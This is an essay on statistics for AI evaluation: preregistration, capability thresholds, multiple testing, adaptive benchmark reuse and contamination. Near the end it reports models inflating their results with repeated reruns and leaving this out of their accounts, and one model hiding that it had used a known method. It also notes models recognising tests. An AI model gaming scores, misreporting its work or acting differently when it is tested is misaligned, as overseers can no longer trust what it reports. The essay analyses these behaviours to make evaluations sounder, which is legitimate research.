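Zhang (2026) used a hash to lock the evaluation plan in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Three models read descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar physics, worked out the rules and made predictions. The pass criteria were in ordinary language, which an evaluator can easily soften after a disappointing result. Zhang therefore stored the hash with the plan, and an automatic check rejected any edited plan that did not match the hash. Zhang could correct a flaw only by publishing a new version and flagging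 the change. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) locked both their plan and their analysis code for *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*. They tested whether giving a transcription model names, biographies and local vocabulary would reduce its errors on old interview tapes from Alaska. The results supported none of their four hypotheses. They then confirmed that the extra information had reached the models, which ruled out the most obvious fault. In a later rerun, error rates varied more from run to run than between conditions. The plan had allowed only one transcription of each recording under each condition, so the locked design was too weak to detect small effects.

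Xu and Chen (2026) preregistered four studies for *What Does a Harness Repair?* after audits showed that the software in an earlier experiment had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. In that experiment, an automated search had apparently found a better harness for a small model. The improvement held up on new data, but that test used the same software and so could not reveal the fault, much as OPERA's second test relied on the same faulty clock. In one of the new studies, searched harnesses raised a larger model's score by 34 points, to about 54%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. In the fourth study, Xu and Chen failed to record some of the required hashes before the first replication run, so they presented all of its results as descriptive.

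Researchers can also hold back part of the data until their plans are fixed. For *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour. They chose their prompts and wrote down their claims using one part of the data, then scored the rest once. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with what they did. The same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched that behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so there was no sign that the models had special knowledge of themselves.

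These outcomes are mostly modest or negative. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies of people also tend to find smaller effects and more null results. Four studies are too few to establish that preregistration had this effect in AI research, but each team gave up ways to make its results look better.

A hash shows that a plan has not changed, but it shows when the researchers wrote the plan only if an outsider, such as a registry, holds a dated copy. The researchers could also have already tried the experiment before committing to the plan. Xu and Chen acknowledge that, because of this, committing to an unreleased model is a stronger standard than theirs.

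### Work that should not be preregistered

Nobody can list in advance everything odd a new model might do, so a plan for exploratory testing would either be too vague to constrain testers or discourage them from following up what they notice. Xu and Chen found the leaked answers only because someone looked for problems after the search had finished.

Hullman (2026) raises a broader objection in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, which criticises AI tools that screen scientific papers for signs of quality, including preregistration. If reviewers reward the signs that a machine can check, researchers will put more effort into those and less into developing theory or deciding what is worth measuring. Similarly, in AI safety, a developer could file a flawless plan for a test that measures the wrong ability, and a regulator who checked only for a plan would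 approve it.

This is a good reason not to require preregistration everywhere, but a weaker objection to using it for claims used to decide whether to release a model. Researchers using Vaccaro's template already label each analysis as exploratory or as a test of a hypothesis. An evaluator can explore freely, treat the findings as leads, and file a plan before testing them on fresh runs.

Some exploratory findings don't need a plan. If a tester happens to find a prompt that gets a model to write working malware, and others can repeat the result, the model has that ability regardless of how the tester found the prompt. A plan is more important for claims that an ability is absent or rare, or that one model is safer than another.

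### What a capability threshold fixes in advance

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer sets it before seeing the result, as physicists do with the five-sigma rule. Unlike that rule, which specifies how strong the evidence must be, a capability threshold may not specify how sure the developer must be that the AI has reached it.

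Anthropic's policy shows the difference. Zinner (2026) describes its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic's overall progress to double in pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. This second route combines fixed criteria with a good deal of judgement:

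| Part of the threshold | What the policy fixes | What Anthropic has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Two years' progress in one year | How to measure progress |
| Comparison | The pace expected without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace seen without it | What the pace would have been without AI |
| Cause | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part | What is plausible and substantial |
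| Outlook | Even greater acceleration seems likely | How likely it is |
| Evidence | Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling | Which forecasts to trust |

Judgements of this kind can be challenged. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

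By the summer, Anthropic was close to the threshold. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a private version of that report that the true figure plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

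METR published a broader study on November 5, after 11 weeks of work, including about 15 staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate also depended on researcher degrees of freedom. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

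Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, it had published a document saying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

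There is a good argument for treating a safety threshold as crossed based on expected results, even though a physicist could not claim a discovery based on data expected next year. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a developer that waits for them will add safeguards late. If it declares the threshold crossed too early, it will take some unnecessary precautions.

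The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check an expectation they have not seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic could publish a hash of those forecasts now and the forecasts when they are no longer sensitive, so that outsiders could check how good its expectations had been. It would also help to let expectations trigger a threshold but never excuse a developer from one that it has crossed according to the measurements.

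The threshold of 2 is precise, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends on both sides of it. A developer could decide to act when the best estimate reaches 2, when the bottom of the range does, or when the top does. With METR's figures, the first rule gives a borderline answer, while the developer would wait under the second and act now under the third. The criteria that Zinner quotes let Anthropic choose the rule, the benchmarks and the comparison models. Developers could make these choices before the measurements come in, as physicists do.

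AI developers can say in advance what they will do when they cross a threshold. Anthropic's plans include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Its policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own. After announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

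### Changing the rules in public

Developers need to be able to correct early mistakes in their policies, so it is reasonable to allow changes if outsiders can see them. Anthropic's page *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, with their original wording and dates. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6 and removed it from the list of current goals on October 19. Readers can compare that claim with the original goal, although Anthropic itself assessed whether it had met the goal.

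Other changes are easier to miss. In its first stock market filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In the November 10 version, it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found these changes by comparing the filings, and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If a developer flagged each change and gave the reason for it, as Zhang did, outsiders would not have to compare versions to find them.

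### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

Physicists' caution about false discoveries can backfire in a safety test. The null hypothesis in such a test is that a model lacks some dangerous ability, so a stricter threshold makes the ability harder to detect.

Suppose that an evaluator tests a model for 40 dangerous abilities. One is present, and the test for it is just large enough that the expected result is 2.5 sigma. Chance moves the actual result up or down by about one sigma, so the probability of detecting the ability is

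Φ(2.5 − z)

where z is the threshold in sigma and Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The usual 5% level corresponds to a threshold of 1.64 sigma, which gives about an 80% chance of detection. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests divides 5% by 40, which raises the threshold to 3.02 sigma. The chance of detection falls to about 30%.

The uncorrected tests produce about two false alarms for every 40 tests with nothing to find, compared with 0.05 after correction. If one of the 40 abilities is always present, the correction prevents about 1.9 false alarms on average but adds 0.5 missed dangers. It is worth making only if a missed danger does less harm than about four false alarms. If only one model in ten has such an ability, that threshold rises to about 39 false alarms. Missing an ability that could help someone cause mass casualties could easily do more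 harm than that, but missing a minor flaw that the developer could fix after release might not.

False alarms can delay useful models or block legitimate work, such as research on vaccines. If most alarms are false, developers may also start to ignore them. Evaluators can avoid much of this by using the first round of tests only to decide what to test again. If they repeat each flagged test on four times as many new tasks, the expected result for the real ability doubles from 2.5 to 5 sigma, because significance grows with the square root of the number of tasks. They can then apply a strict threshold of 3 sigma and still detect the ability nearly every time.

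| Approach | Chance of detecting the ability | Average false alarms in 40 tests with nothing to find |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 80% | 2 |
| Bonferroni correction | 30% | 0.05 |
| 5% level, then retest at 3 sigma | 79% | 0.003 |

When there is nothing to find, the retests add about 20% to the total testing. Evaluators who lack the resources for a retest, or have no fresh tasks, must choose between the first two rows. They should make that choice in advance by estimating how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

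The physicists' caution is still appropriate for claims used to justify relaxing safeguards or to advertise a model. A developer that says a new model is safer than its predecessor should have to meet a high standard of evidence. If it made 40 comparisons and reported only the best one, it should correct for all 40.

### Looking for the most a model can do

A developer who tries 27 versions of a model and advertises the luckiest score is misleading people, but an evaluator is right to try 27 ways of getting dangerous help from one model. A determined attacker will try many methods too, and the evaluator wants to know what the model can do for someone who finds the best one.

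Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompting methods on a model, with 100 attempts each. One method has a true success rate of 20%, and the others have a true rate of 10%. The average is 10.5%, which hides the method an attacker would use. Reporting the highest score is better, but that score is partly luck. If all 20 methods had a true rate of 10%, the highest score would still be about 15% or 16% on average. A developer with a threshold at 15% might then add safeguards in response to noise.

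Fresh runs remove this luck, just as they do for the winner on a leaderboard. The evaluator picks the best method, runs it another 300 times and reports only the new runs. If the method's true success rate is 10%, the new score will usually be between 8% and 12%.

Rerunning a method on the same tasks removes the luck of individual runs. But if the evaluator refined the method while watching its results on those tasks, the method may suit them unusually well, so the final runs need new tasks. The first round also needs enough tasks. Xu and Chen cite work by Hu and Tang in which an automated search kept any change that raised the score. When the search used only 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on new ones. With 256 tasks, the gap was much smaller.

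The fresh score will still tend to underestimate what the model can do. The method that won the first round may not be the best of the 20, and someone else may think of a better one. A high score therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right method. The score for a single attempt can also understate the risk when people can try again. An attacker who can recognise a success and has a 10% chance on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

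A plan for this kind of test should set a minimum effort, such as a number of methods, hours of expert time and a computing budget. It should let evaluators do more if they have a promising idea, but not stop early because the score is well below the threshold. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by giving up early.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

Safety evaluators often hope to see no failures. Suppose a model faces 300 independent attempts to make it misbehave and resists them all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluator can exclude failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials, and physicists set upper limits in the same way when they see no events.

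A failure rate just below 1% would still mean thousands of failures in a million uses. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts will pass all 300 trials about 74% of the time. The evaluator needs about 3,000 clean trials to exclude that rate with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to exclude one failure in 10,000. A more serious danger may call for 99% confidence, at which 300 clean trials exclude only rates above about 1.5%.

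The bound is weaker if the trials are not independent or the grader misses some failures. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials and can exclude only failure rates above about 10%. If all 300 trials are independent but the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 2%.

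The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. An evaluator who draws 300 requests at random from real use learns about that kind of use, but not about a skilled attacker, a different harness or a longer conversation. The limit may not apply to the same requests outside the test if the model can tell the test from real use. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looks fake.

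## Repeated use of the same test

Suppose a model fails 15 of 300 safety trials. The developer trains it to resist those 15 prompts, runs the same 300 trials again and sees no failures. The usual formula would now exclude failure rates above about 1%. But if the model has learned to resist only those particular prompts, it will still fail about 5% of new ones. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that the trials had no influence on the model.

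In adaptive evaluation, earlier results on the same items shape what a developer builds, tries or reports next, so nobody can list all the attempts in advance. Choosing the best of 27 finished models is a simpler problem, because someone could list all 27 before the test.

### One hundred random answer sheets

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and a developer knows nothing about the subject. The developer fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing coins, submits them one at a time and receives a score for each. The developer then flips every answer on each sheet that scored below half, so a sheet with 490 right answers becomes one with 510. Finally, the developer combines the 100 sheets by taking the majority answer to each question.

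The combined sheet will score about 60%. A random sheet's score differs from 500 by 12.6 on average, and after the inversions every difference is upward. The sheets now average 512.6 right answers, so each has a 51.26% chance of being right on any given question. The expected number of right votes on a question is 51.26 out of 100, and chance typically moves that number by 5. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about Φ(1.26/5), or 60%. For k sheets and n questions, the formula is

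expected score ≈ Φ(√(2/π) × √(k/n))

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Combined sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

On new questions, the combined sheet would score 50%.

A fixed trials factor does not correct for this. A score of 60% on 1,000 yes/no questions is 6.3 sigma above guessing. The developer submitted 100 sheets and then the combined one, and a Bonferroni correction for 101 tries still leaves about 5.5 sigma, enough to claim a discovery in particle physics. The correction fails because it assumes that every sheet was fixed before the test, and the last one was not. Each score determined whether the developer kept or inverted a sheet, so the 100 scores could have led to as many as 2¹⁰⁰ different final sheets, about 10³⁰. Correcting for all of them removes the false discovery, but then even a developer with real knowledge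 would need about 69% to pass.

A developer who keeps every prompt change that raises a benchmark score and reverses every change that lowers it is doing something similar to entering random answers and keeping those that score well, even if each change seems sensible.

### Revealing less of each score

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse a held-out test safely by controlling what the analyst learns from it. The analyst can work freely with a separate training set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, guards the held-out set:

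1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the algorithm calculates its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, for instance within 4 points, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the candidate did about as well on the held-out set.
3. If they are further apart, the algorithm returns the held-out score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
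4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold so that no single test item has much influence on what the analyst sees. The analyst therefore cannot adapt to the quirks of individual items. The number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but much faster with the budget, which is the number of times the analyst may overfit, or do well on the training set for reasons that don't carry over.

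Dwork and colleagues tested this on 20,000 random data points with random labels, half for training and half held out. Their simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label in both halves, then combined the best 500. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out half, although no method could beat 50% on random labels. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. When they included 20 weakly informative variables, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

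The formal guarantee requires far more data than that experiment used. Under the theorem, an organiser who wants 100 answers accurate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, needs about 14 million test items. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and the method may work well with much less data, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

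A simpler method suits leaderboards. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, lets participants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed showing a team a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best:

1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the team's best published score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
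3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

A team can improve only so many times. With a margin of 1 point, it can see at most about 100 new scores, however many thousands of entries it submits. This limits the number of different histories that could have led to any submission, and the Ladder's guarantee corrects for all of them. With k submissions and n test items, the largest error in a published best score grows roughly as

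(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

If the organiser publishes every score, the error can grow as √(k/n), as it does with the random sheets. Only about five of 100 random sheets would set a new record, even if no margin were required, so the developer would learn little from the other 95.

Blum and Hardt tried a version of the random-sheet attack that keeps only the better sheets. It inflated the score greatly under Kaggle's ordinary rules but only slightly under the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest under the Ladder, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly tested whether the Ladder would make an already reliable leaderboard worse.

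The Ladder's guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 1,000 questions, 100 submissions and a margin of 10 points, it allows errors of more than 30 points. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness that lets participants severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the test set is small. Participants can open extra accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also gives honest developers no feedback on attempts that fall short of their best, so they can't tell how far short they fell.

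### Freezing a shortlist

Developers now often let software search for a good prompt. The software writes candidate prompts, tries them on practice questions, and revises the promising ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a method called SIREN for reporting a score after such a search:

1. Let the search finish and freeze the shortlist of prompts it produced.
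2. Take a separate pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlisted prompts on one half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Score the prompts on the other half, and average those scores using the weights.
5. Repeat with different random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times, without rerunning the search.

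With enough questions, the resulting confidence intervals are valid for the frozen shortlist. They account for chance variation in both the prompt weighting and the final scores.

The team tested SIREN on 11 open-weight models, using maths and law questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. After a random search for maths prompts, the best prompt's score was on average 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate matched it almost exactly. However, the reference value used SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal. In the main setting, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. SIREN therefore estimated something close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts, whereas a developer would normally deploy the best one.

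Zhang and colleagues also used fresh data to check each method against the value it was meant to estimate. Reporting the best prompt's score was off by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN was off by 0.24. Both methods used a pool of questions that were not used in the search, which probably mattered more than the weighting. The weighting more clearly improves the uncertainty estimates. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, 95% intervals contained the right value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with SIREN's weights, compared with 89.8% when the method picked a single winner.

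SIREN does not cover open-ended search. If a developer dislikes the result, revises the prompts and reuses the same pool, the pool has become part of the search.

### Looking again as the data arrive

Physicists face a milder version of this problem when they check for a signal repeatedly as a collider collects data. Grosso and colleagues call the added risk of a false alarm the "look-elsewhen" effect. A chance excess may cross the discovery threshold and later fade, and physicists who check often are more likely to see it while it is above the threshold.

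This risk is small with a five-sigma threshold. The largest significance that chance produces grows roughly as √(2 log log n), where n is the number of events. Going from a million events to a billion raises it only from about 2.3 to 2.5. Physicists also tend to analyse a few large data sets instead of checking every day. The risk is larger at the thresholds common in AI evaluation. An evaluator who runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of tasks will get a false positive about 19% of the time.

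One remedy from clinical trials is to plan a few interim checks and divide the permitted 5% risk among them. Another is to use e-values, which need no schedule. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. An e-value of 20, which corresponds to the gambler turning one dollar into 20, is good evidence that the null hypothesis is wrong.

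To compare two models, an evaluator can bet on each task where exactly one of them succeeds, which is a coin toss if they are equally good. Suppose the evaluator suspects that model A wins 60% of these disagreements. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 1.2 whenever A wins and by 0.8 whenever B wins. In the earlier example, one model won 25 of 45 disagreements, which gives

1.2²⁵ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.1

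The evaluator has gained almost nothing, so the evidence is very weak. If A really wins 60% of disagreements, the evaluator will need about 150 disagreements on average to reach 20 dollars.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every task, stop as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars, or add more tasks after a disappointing start. An ordinary p-value is not valid when the number of tasks depends on the results in this way.

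E-values can also account for searching in several places. The average of 27 e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if the models' results are correlated, but the largest of them is not. If one variant's e-value is 540 and the other 26 are zero, the average is 20. The evaluator may weight some variants more heavily, but must choose the weights in advance.

This flexibility reduces sensitivity when the amount of data is fixed. If A wins ten disagreements out of ten, the ordinary p-value is about 0.1%, but the bet above reaches only 6.2 dollars. A bolder bet would have done better in this case but much worse in a close contest. The evaluator must also have some idea of what effect to bet on, and Grosso and colleagues see no clear way to construct powerful e-values for searches that leave the signal unspecified. They do not recommend replacing p-values in a standard analysis of a fixed data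 set.

E-values also require new data for each bet. A developer can change the model between batches if each batch contains new tasks. A second run through the same 500 tasks is not a valid new bet, because the developer has already seen the results of the first run.

### Less overfitting than expected

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same photographs for almost ten years. If they had overfitted to these photographs, their classifiers should have done worse on new ones. The most recent classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had more time to adapt to the old photographs.

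Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new versions of two popular tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They drew photographs from the same sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better, newer models usually lost less. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

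The team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When it kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. The reported progress was real, although this result does not rule out a small amount of overfitting that affected all models alike.

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner check, because the site divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. If the split is random, the two parts are equally hard, and a gap between their scores suggests overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found that the gap was typically less than 1 percentage point in those scored by accuracy. These small gaps were more frequent than chance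 would explain, especially among the top submissions. The contests with larger gaps had unusual data. In one, the split was not random; in another, the public part had only 90 items; and in a third, about 4,000 items came from seven people.

Even when public and private scores differ little on average, the public leader may not be the best entry. In a Kaggle contest to detect Higgs bosons in simulated data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), it led the public ranking but finished eighth. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a search-engine benchmark, in which the public leader ranked about third or fourth on 45 private queries. With so few queries, some of the drop may have been noise. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally rise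 together, though both can vary considerably.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why overfitting is much milder than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Trying another similar model therefore adds little chance of a lucky score. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers often check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one, as if they were using the Ladder. Other researchers cited by Mania and colleagues point out that developers make limited use of old results, and that having many possible labels also helps. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals very little about the right one when there are 1,000 options, although it settles a yes/no question.

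The size of the tests also helped. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs are enough to measure about 257,000 models, all chosen in advance, to within 1 point with 95% confidence. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. The worst-case error from adaptive reuse grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of tries and n is the size of the test, so after the same number of tries it is ten times as large on SWE-bench Verified as on ImageNet.

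Recent results for language models fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found only small errors when they scored a frozen shortlist on separate questions. The automated search that Xu and Chen cite overfitted badly with 16 tasks but much less with 256. The image studies are therefore reassuring about large tests, but not about a small test used in an automatic loop that may try thousands of changes. The effect of reuse is also harder to isolate in language models, because their training data may include the test.

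### New collisions and new questions

Physicists who doubt a result can usually collect more data from the same process, as ATLAS and CMS did with the 750 GeV bump. The new collisions were no easier or harder than the old ones, and the physicists could measure changes in the beam or detector.

An AI evaluator has to write new tasks, and even a careful copy of an old test may differ in difficulty. Recht and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to reproduce ImageNet's original mix of photographs. The difference in difficulty probably accounted for most of the 11-point drop in accuracy they measured, which is far larger than the typical effect of reuse on Kaggle. If a coding model scores 70% on an old test and 60% on its replacement, the drop alone doesn't show that the developer overfitted the old one.

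Evaluators can avoid this by writing the reserve tasks at the same time as the original ones. Suppose an organisation writes 2,000 tasks, divides them at random into four sets of 500, and publishes one. Any difference in difficulty between the sets is due to chance. When the organisation opens the second set, it can estimate that difference by testing an older model, built before anyone saw either set. If the older model scores the same on both sets but a new model scores 8 points lower on the second, the new model has probably benefited from exposure to the first.

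This plan is weak because reserve tasks go out of date. SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, and OpenAI stopped using it 18 months later. A reserve set from 2024 would have been just as easy for the models of 2026. A coding test loses its value once most leading models solve nearly everything in it, whereas proton collisions do not become easier to analyse as physicists improve.

Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, instead add new questions regularly. Their organisers can hold the difficulty roughly steady by running older models on each new set, as long as those models are still available. They also need to label each version clearly. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how several versions of a famous data set of iris flowers circulated for years with different measurements, so published results from many papers are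 not necessarily comparable.

### Private tests and who can see them

A private test keeps the questions away from developers, but developers still learn something from every score. The argument about the random sheets shows how soon a private test could wear out in the worst case. If a developer receives only a pass or a fail each time, k verdicts can lead to at most 2ᵏ different models. The measured scores of all of them will be within ε of their long-run values, with 95% confidence, as long as

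2 × 2ᵏ × e^(−2nε²) ≤ 5%

For an accuracy of 10 points, the guarantee lasts this long:

| Tasks in the private test | Pass/fail verdicts | Scores to the nearest percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 138 | 21 |

The Kaggle results suggest that most developers will do much less damage than this. But the table shows why an evaluator might report only whether a model crossed a threshold. It also shows why a large private test is valuable, since ten times as many tasks support about 15 times as many verdicts.

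Keeping a test private is difficult. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the developer the questions and trust it not to keep them. Sometimes the developer also pays for the test.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI said its contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and acknowledged that it should have pushed harder for transparency. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train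 on the problems.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken that agreement. However, a developer with the problems and answers can adapt to a test without training on it, for example by running the test many times and adjusting the prompts, tools or computing budget. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The gap between that score and OpenAI's December score does not prove overfitting, because the two tests used different versions of the model, different computing budgets and different sets of problems.

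Epoch AI sensibly held back the solutions to 50 problems to check for such effects, but an estimate from 50 problems is noisy. For a model that solves 25% of them, the standard error is about 6 points, so the check would detect a large advantage from access but could easily miss one of 5 points. Holding back more solutions would help, as would a public count of how many times each developer had run the test.

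## When the system learns or recognises the test

An AI model's training data may include the evaluation plan or the test questions, and the model may act differently when it recognises a test. Electrons behave the same whether or not a physicist has published a plan to measure them. Physicists also have a theory that predicts what they should see if there is nothing new to find, while AI evaluators usually have no such theory.

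### Answers the model has already seen

Language models train on much of the public internet, so test questions and their answers can end up in the training data. This is called contamination. Suppose that a model could solve 60% of the tasks in a test without help, and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. If p is the share it could solve and c the share it has memorised,

score = p + c(1 − p)

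which is 68% here. A larger test with the same share of memorised tasks would measure the 68% more precisely without bringing it any closer to 60%.

Developers try to remove copies of well-known tests from their training data, but paraphrases and close variants are much harder to find. Developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, without using any of its questions. König and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to compare old and new models. Newer models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, either because their designs are better or because their training data increasingly resemble the benchmarks. One remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test. When only some older models get this practice, they can gain an advantage over the other older models similar to the one newer models have, and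 it disappears once all the models have practised. However, outsiders can seldom retrain the strongest commercial models.

Even a test built around something new can soon become contaminated. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI study that asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. That method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

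Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They had memorised details of the method, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for that name, but did not mention SDPO in its account of the work. Evaluators may therefore be unable to reuse an old task on a newer model, whereas physicists can repeat an old measurement with a better detector.

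Contamination normally raises scores, so a contaminated model's failure is stronger evidence of a limitation than a clean model's. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 matched the original SDPO result. Owen and Bye conclude that models still have trouble both generating ideas and carrying them out, though a better harness might have helped.

The study also found that when Sol and Fable 5 made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. This is the winner's curse again, but here the system under test chooses the best result. Physicists' methods can help, since an evaluator can count the reruns in the logs and correct for them, or run the final method afresh and report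 only that score.

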